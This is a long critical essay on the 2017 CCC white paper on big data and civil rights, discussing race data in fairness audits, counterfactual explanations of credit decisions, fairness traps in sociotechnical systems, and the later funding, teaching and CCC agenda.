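The paper would have been more useful here if it had separated two uses of race data. A lender can use race to test a model, as ProPublica did, without giving race to the model. Other methods need race when the decision is made, for example to apply a different cutoff to each group. In the United States, that risks being disparate treatment, which is a much bigger legal problem than keeping a confidential file for testing.

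The European Union permits the collection under strict conditions. Its AI Act originally let developers of high-risk systems, which include many hiring and credit tools, process sensitive personal data such as ethnic origin when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, moved this permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems and models. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They may not pass the sensitive data to anyone else, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends, whichever comes first.

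The article does not require these newly included organisations to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have that duty, but the same reform delayed it for many of them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the date for systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers hiring and credit, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For now, a European company may collect the data but usually does not have to.

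American policy is moving in the other direction. In July 2026 the EEOC proposed ending the workforce reports that companies with at least 100 employees have filed since 1966, along with the record-keeping rules that go with them. The EEOC (2026) puts the cost to employers at almost $275 million a year. Its main argument is that requiring employers to sort their workers by race and sex, when nobody has alleged discrimination, is in "direct tension" with a duty to be colourblind. The agency would keep its power to demand specific records when it investigates a complaint.

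These reports can't replace a model audit, since they count employees and not applicants. But Olson and Savage note that the EEOC has used them to guide its enforcement priorities and inform some investigations. Without them, the agency would depend more on complaints, and a rejected applicant rarely knows how a model treated other applicants. Like the EEOC, Barocas and colleagues worried that such data can encourage discrimination. They treated this as a problem to manage, since nobody can calculate a false positive rate by race without the data.

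### Explaining a model and explaining a decision

Even if a model passes a fairness test, a rejected applicant still won't know the reason for the decision. Barocas and colleagues distinguished between understanding a whole model and understanding a single decision. They thought researchers had studied how to explain single decisions even less, although this might be easier and more useful in practice.

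Understanding the whole model matters most to the people who must decide whether to use it. The white paper gives the example of a model for pneumonia patients. It quotes Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, who wrote that the model "instructed doctors to send patients with asthma home" although they were at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records as needing further care.

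This second-hand version is misleading. In the original work, which Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, researchers were trying to predict deaths from pneumonia. Asthma patients looked safe because intensive care had kept more of them alive. The researchers found this pattern in a model they could read, and it helped persuade them that a more accurate neural network was too risky to use on patients because it might contain similar errors that nobody could see. They caught the mistake in time, which makes the original story a better argument for readable models than the white paper's version.

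For single decisions, the white paper favours what researchers now call a *counterfactual explanation*, an account of what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Provost had helped develop the idea. Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, studied software that keeps advertisements off objectionable web pages. They defined an explanation as a minimal set of words whose removal would change the classification. The software classified one page as adult content because of six words, including "welcome". They were puzzled by "welcome" until they realised that adult sites often greet visitors with a request to confirm their age.

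The same method works for a loan. Suppose a lender assigns applicants risk points and refuses anyone with 4 or more. An applicant gets 3 points for having been in her job only a short time, 2 for shopping at merchants that defaulters use, and 1 for a recent move, for a total of 6.

| Evidence removed | Points left | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Recent move | 5 | Refused |
| Merchants | 4 | Refused |
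| Job tenure | 3 | Approved |
| Merchants and recent move | 3 | Approved |

The lender has two valid explanations for refusing her. One is her short job tenure, and the other is the merchants and the move together. Neither contains anything unnecessary, since putting back any part of it restores the refusal. The job explanation is shorter and less embarrassing for the lender, which may not want to discuss how it judges the shops she uses. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which appeared some months after the white paper, recommends that in many situations people get several different explanations, not just the one that changes least.

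Credit is an awkward use for the method, however, because Martens and Provost excluded applications such as credit scoring, where regulators often want every possible decision to be justifiable before the lender starts using the model. They wrote that the prevailing view was that this required a model people could understand as a whole. The white paper uses a refused loan as its main example but doesn't mention the exclusion.

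### What could the applicant change?

An applicant may care less about why the lender refused her than about what to do next. Barocas and colleagues distinguish explaining a decision from identifying which features she could most easily change to get a different result. In a footnote they call the second task much more difficult, because it depends on cause and effect in her life and how hard each change would be for her, as well as on how the model turns inputs into outputs.

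Suppose the points for job tenure will disappear in ten months, those for the move in six, and those for the merchants after three months of shopping elsewhere. The shortest explanation is still her job, but she would get the loan four months sooner by changing where she shops and waiting out the move. If her current shops save her a lot of money, though, waiting ten months may suit her better. The lender's model doesn't include these waiting times or her savings.

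In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) turned this difficulty into a broader criticism, which also covers the "principal reasons" that US credit laws already require lenders to give. Counterfactual explanations and principal reasons both highlight a few features and withhold the rest, and both are useful only under assumptions that are easy to overlook. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Another is that the feature matters only for this decision, but our applicant might turn down a better-paid job to protect her tenure. A third is that the model will stay the same, but the lender may replace it while she spends ten months following the advice.

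They also object that these explanations give decision makers unchecked power, since the lender chooses which features to highlight. Revealing more would reduce that power but also expose more of a model the lender wants to keep hidden. This is a serious problem for the white paper's proposal, and better algorithms for finding counterfactuals would not solve it. A regulator could require lenders to disclose every minimal explanation, but with hundreds of features there might be thousands.

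### Control over personal data

The white paper also suggests that people might control which data a system uses about them. Its example is a person who does not want visits to gay rights websites to affect decisions. People first need to know which data led to which inference before they can have this control.

In *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals* (2016), Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues, including Provost, tested how much people would have to hide to avoid being targeted. They used the Facebook Likes of 164,883 Americans who had agreed to share them to build models that predicted 23 characteristics, including sexual orientation, religion and drug use. For each characteristic, they assumed an advertiser would target the 10% of users with the highest scores. They then removed each targeted user's most revealing Likes one at a time until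 the score fell below the cutoff.

On average, this took hiding between seven and eight of the hundreds of Likes that a typical user had. It was usually easier when the inference was wrong. For example, users whom the model correctly identified as Muslim had to hide about 28 Likes on average, but those it misidentified had to hide only three.

The company can easily undo this control. When Chen and colleagues switched to another standard type of model, which counts related Likes as separate pieces of evidence, the average rose to about 50, while predictive performance fell only slightly. Their test also kept the cutoff fixed while one person at a time hid Likes. If everybody hid Likes and the advertiser still wanted the top 10%, it would lower the cutoff, and some people who had hidden enough to leave the target group would be back in it.

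Users would also need the company to tell them which Likes to hide, but recent proposals would have companies disclose less than that. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) argues that companies should disclose the categories of inference they draw, with their sources, intended uses and possible effects. People often know that a company collects their data, but not that it can combine the data to infer their health, finances or politics. A Facebook user would learn from such a notice that the company infers religion, but not which of her Likes revealed hers.

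## What did the paper ask funders and universities to do, and what followed?

Research on fair and explainable models needs money and trained people, and Barocas and colleagues asked for both. Sorted by addressee, their requests were:

- Funders should give computer scientists incentives to work on civil rights, pay for research on detecting bias and explaining decisions, and train people who are expert in both law and data science. Merely introducing the two communities to each other would not be enough.
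- Universities should teach ethics in all their data science courses and broaden the ethics training they give researchers.
- Schools need ready-made teaching materials.

The paper names no budget, programme or deadline, so a funder could pay for two fellowships or two hundred and nobody could judge whether that met its request. The CCC's blog summary of the paper omits transparency, so a programme officer who read only the summary would not have learned that Barocas and colleagues wanted funding for research on explanations.

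The most distinctive request is for people with both kinds of expertise. It rests on the claim that lawyers cannot easily define fairness and leave data scientists to build it. The COMPAS dispute illustrates how either could make a mistake and discover it only after handing over the work. A lawyer who did not know the mathematics might ask for a score that passes both ProPublica's test and Northpointe's, without realising that the two conflict. A data scientist unfamiliar with the law might equalise error rates between races by giving each race its own cutoff, which risks being disparate treatment.

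This is convincing about what a team needs to know, but less convincing about whether one person needs to know all of it. A lawyer and a non-lawyer wrote *Big Data's Disparate Impact* together.

### Should some of these systems exist at all?

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) criticizes the whole approach. It argues that fairness is a property of courts and workplaces, not of the software inside them. Computing students learn early to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore everything around it, and the paper argues that fairness research has inherited this habit.

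Suppose a risk tool recommends releasing 60 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. Judges follow it for the first group, but in the second they detain a quarter of the people it would release. They end up releasing 60% of one group and 45% of the other, although a test of the tool alone would show perfect parity. Selbst and colleagues call this the *framing trap*, and they describe four more:

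- The *portability trap* is reusing a "fair" method in a new setting. A résumé screen that wrongly passes someone costs the employer an interview, while a court tool that wrongly flags someone may keep that person in jail.
- The *formalism trap* is mistaking a formula for the full meaning of fairness. Firing someone because of race is illegal and firing the same person for a lawful reason is not, yet the outcome is identical.
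- The *ripple effect trap* is forgetting that people change their behaviour once the tool arrives. Judges who see a risk score every day may start to care more about risk than about rehabilitation.
- The *solutionism trap* is overlooking the possibility that the best solution involves no technology. Researchers who start from a model and gradually take in more of its surroundings never get to ask whether anyone should build it.

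The solutionism trap is the most serious for the white paper, and Barocas later co-wrote a much harsher version of the argument. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues examine systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them based on those predictions. They imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a model of each teenager's accident risk. Wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, so the model favours teenagers from rich districts, and families move there to get their children a licence. Because accidents are rare, the developers have trained the model partly on speeding violations. It works less well than they promised, and the teenagers it rejects cannot find out why.

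Wang and colleagues collected 47 real systems of this kind and studied eight closely, including COMPAS and the health-care program that predicted costs. They found at least partial evidence of all seven of their objections in all eight. They called such systems "presumptively illegitimate" and argued that developers should have to show that a system is not harmful, and should not be allowed to proceed without satisfactory answers. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they state the thesis more mildly, writing that the concerns cause this kind of system to "fail on its own terms".

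Xerox's hiring software, one of the white paper's two success stories, fits their definition exactly.

The white paper can be partly defended because its section on looking beyond the algorithm blames unfairness on the people who set up the prediction task, not just on the code. But the five choices it lists all concern how to set up the task, not whether to have one. Passi and Barocas came closer to that question in 2019, when they considered the view that data science encourages people to ask questions "better left unasked". They found this view unhelpful because it overlooks the work of turning a vague aim into a prediction task.

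A better defence is that the alternative may be worse. According to Wright (2018), in *Data, Algorithms, and Fairness Panel*, Barocas said at a CCC panel in October 2017 that critics without technical training should compare an algorithm's bias with the bias in existing decisions before dismissing the algorithm. That is fair, because a manager's prejudice is no more acceptable than an algorithm's bias. However, a simple formula is another alternative. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that, on a range of tasks, a formula a clerk could work out by hand is about as accurate as a learned model. An applicant can also read such a formula and dispute it.

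The presumption against all such systems still seems too broad. A new target removed most of the bias from one of the eight, the health-care program. That doesn't answer the other six objections, but it shows that redesign can accomplish a lot. It also matters whether a system is used to give out help or punishment, and the eight include both kinds.

### Predicting who needs help is different from helping

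One of the seven objections, that an accurate prediction is not enough to decide what to do, has become a research programme of its own. Suppose a college can counsel only one of two students. The first has a 60% chance of dropping out because she plans to start a company, and counselling would lower it to 58%. The second has a 40% chance because he is failing mathematics, and counselling would lower it to 20%. A perfect model would rank the first student as the higher risk, but counselling the second would reduce the risk of dropping out by ten times as much.

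In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), Narayanan uses a similar pair of students to argue that researchers should model the effect of an intervention instead of the risk. For an overview of how to do this, he cites *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) by Liu, Raji and colleagues. Barocas is one of its many co-authors.

Narayanan had worked on fairness for years and wrote a textbook on it with Barocas and Hardt, but he thinks the movement has been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm from automated decisions. His main example is hiring. Vendors advertise that their tools have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows none has let outsiders test whether the tools predict job performance. When journalists tested one video-interview product, the same applicant scored much higher with a bookshelf edited into the background.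 A tool that scored people at random would pass an audit for group parity, because it would accept about the same share of every group.

He does name some successes. Facebook changed how it targets certain advertisements, Amazon scrapped a résumé screener that was biased against women, and a British police force altered a risk tool that flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. He says none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and legal pressure. Explanations and appeals for individuals, which belong to the white paper's third area, have been much harder to win because they require paid staff and so remove much of the saving from automation.

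Narayanan also recalls Barocas warning in 2017 that many fairness methods might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance once people noticed. The federal government's campaign against disparate impact looks a lot like that resistance.

### What the CCC did next

The Computing Community Consortium (CCC) kept the white paper on its reading lists for about three years. Its *Past Task Forces* page includes the paper under four groups: Convergence of Data and Computing (2015–2017); Privacy and Fairness (2015–2018); Fairness and Accountability (2018–2019); and Fairness, Accountability, Disinformation, and Explainability (2019–2020). The first listing is odd, since that group dealt mainly with big data and high-performance computing. The other three lists are nearly the same, so the later groups may have copied the earlier list.

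Barocas's talk at the October 2017 panel had the sceptical title "What is the Problem to Which Fair Machine Learning is the Solution?" He covered much the same causes of bias as the white paper. Wright introduced the panel with two sentences taken almost word for word from the white paper's abstract, without mentioning the paper.

A month later Cathy O'Neil wrote in the *New York Times* that academics had been "asleep at the wheel" while algorithms changed people's lives. The CCC's chair, Beth Mynatt, replied in a letter to the newspaper, and *CCC Responds to New York Times Article* (Mynatt, Zorn and colleagues, 2017) expanded on her letter. Elizabeth Bradley, one of the white paper's authors, helped draft this longer reply, but it did not mention the white paper, which the CCC had published on the same subject five months earlier.

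Perhaps the paper would have been awkward evidence. In June, Bradley had put her name to the statement that computing did not broadly accept these questions as important research problems. In November, she and her co-authors described a "large groundswell of work" on them. Both statements can be true, since many people in a field can work on something it does not yet reward, but in the June statement Bradley had conceded a good part of O'Neil's complaint.

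Mynatt and colleagues' main evidence was *differential privacy*, a mathematical theory of how to limit what anyone can learn about a person from data on a group. It had begun as pure theory, and Apple and Google were now using it. Mynatt and colleagues hoped that definitions of fairness would follow the same path. Selbst and colleagues argued nearly the opposite fourteen months later. The analogy also has a weakness, because researchers had largely settled on one definition of differential privacy, while the leading definitions of fairness contradict one another.

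### Two workshops

About fifty experts from universities, industry and government attended the CCC's first fairness workshop in Philadelphia in March 2018. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) reported that fairness had grown from a niche topic into a major subfield within two years, but that understanding of its basic questions was still at an early stage.

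One problem that "Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights" raised is that a process can be unfair even if each of its parts is fair. Suppose a résumé screen passes women at 80% of the men's rate, and an interviewer then passes the remaining women at 80% of the rate for the remaining men. Each stage just satisfies the four-fifths rule, but women get through the whole process at 64% of the men's rate. Hiring in stages is one of the simpler cases because the ratios multiply predictably. In other arrangements, such as auctions for advertising space, the result may not satisfy any definition of fairness even if every bidder behaves fairly.

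Another problem is that an employer can achieve parity by race and by sex and still reject everyone in a group defined by both. Suppose 50 black men, 50 black women, 50 white men and 50 white women apply for jobs. An employer that accepts only the black men and the white women, and accepts all of them, has accepted half of each race and half of each sex but no black women. Researchers were trying to fix this by requiring parity across a very large number of overlapping subgroups, but someone still has to decide which subgroups count.

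The workshop deliberately concentrated on theory. Two years after the white paper, a second CCC workshop in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in May 2019 added economists, lawyers, policymakers and business leaders. Douglas (2019), in *Economics and Fairness Workshop Report Released*, quotes its report as finding a "paucity of work" that measures how algorithms affect outcomes. The effect is hard to measure because a judge who follows a score might have made the same decision without it. The participants also asked whether regulating algorithms drives firms back to methods that are harder to inspect.

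### Money from NSF and Amazon

The closest match to the investment the white paper requested was a joint NSF and Amazon programme on fairness in AI. Henry Kautz, who ran the responsible NSF division, told Nextgov (*How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias*) that each partner intended to provide about $10 million over three years. The partners announced awards in 2020, 2021 and 2022. In the third round NSF listed 13 projects that would share up to $9.5 million, or about $730,000 each. One used explainable AI to study risk scores in juvenile justice, and another dealt with graduate admissions.

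Amazon helped pay for research into a kind of product it sells. According to the NSF synopsis, the company played no role in choosing the winners. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but applicants may still have avoided topics Amazon might dislike.

The programme's topics included bias, explanation and accountability, and overlapped a good deal with the white paper's, but its purpose was different. According to the synopsis, the research would help the public accept AI systems and help the country profit from them. The synopsis does not mention civil rights, and the ten relevant disciplines it names, from statistics to sociology, do not include law. A programme designed around the white paper would very likely have included law.

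Kautz said that training students mattered to NSF, but he described training that exposed them to industry and possible jobs there. That helps the students, but it does not produce the scholars of law and data science whom Barocas and colleagues wanted. NSF has since archived the programme.

### Ethics in computing courses

Before the white paper existed, Harvard had begun teaching ethics in a way very close to the paper's advice. *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2018) describes a pilot that began in the spring of 2017 with one doctoral student in philosophy and four computing courses, and grew to fourteen courses within three semesters. A philosopher and the course's professor choose an ethical problem connected to the technical material, then the philosopher teaches it in one or two classes and sets an assignment.

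The machine-learning course used a hiring case based on Barocas and Selbst's article, along with the impossibility result of Kleinberg and colleagues. Students had to design a hiring algorithm that reduced disparate impact and defend their choices. In every course, more than 80% of the students surveyed found the sessions interesting, but nobody tested whether the sessions changed what students later built.

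Grosz and colleagues say they spread ethics across many courses because students needed repeated practice. Even students who cared about ethics quickly forgot it once they had a technical problem to solve. The same reasoning supports the white paper's recommendation. But Harvard also split the work between a philosopher and a computer scientist, which seems to have worked well in the classroom. Other universities would have found this much easier to copy than hiring professors with both kinds of training.

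### How much credit does the white paper deserve?

It is hard to trace much of this to the white paper. Passi and Barocas cite it and build directly on its section about problem formulation, but Barocas was continuing his own work. Neither NSF's synopsis nor its 2022 announcement mentions the paper, and Kautz said the agency had been funding fairness research "for some time".

The dates also count against the idea that the white paper caused the field's growth. The two years of explosive growth that Chouldechova and Roth describe began around 2016, and the paper came out in 2017. The field's conference, FAT*, first met in February 2018, but it grew out of workshops that Hardt and Barocas started in 2014. Narayanan attributes the growth to a feedback loop in which news coverage of biased algorithms created demand for more investigations, which led to more coverage. ProPublica's article on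 COMPAS surely did more to start that loop than the white paper, which was eight pages long and addressed to funders.

On the page that lists the white paper, the CCC says that one of its earlier roadmaps helped to launch the National Robotics Initiative, and that the White House science office credited CCC papers with helping to shape the Federal Big Data Initiative. It makes no such claim for *Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights*. The paper may have influenced people in unrecorded conversations, but the CCC depends on renewable grants and would have had good reason to mention any influence.

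### The CCC's agenda in 2026

The last CCC task force with fairness in its name ended in 2020. A group on computing and "challenges to humanity" took up bias again in 2021–2022, alongside climate change.

On 20 August 2026, Mackoul announced that NSF had renewed the CCC's funding for four years, through 2030. The first two events under the new grant are a workshop in Austin, Texas, on sustainable computing and an online discussion of computing's energy demands. Topics in preparation include AI agents for hardware design and quantum computing. None of the announced topics concerns discrimination or civil rights, but the list is short, and the CCC invites any computing researcher to propose a workshop.
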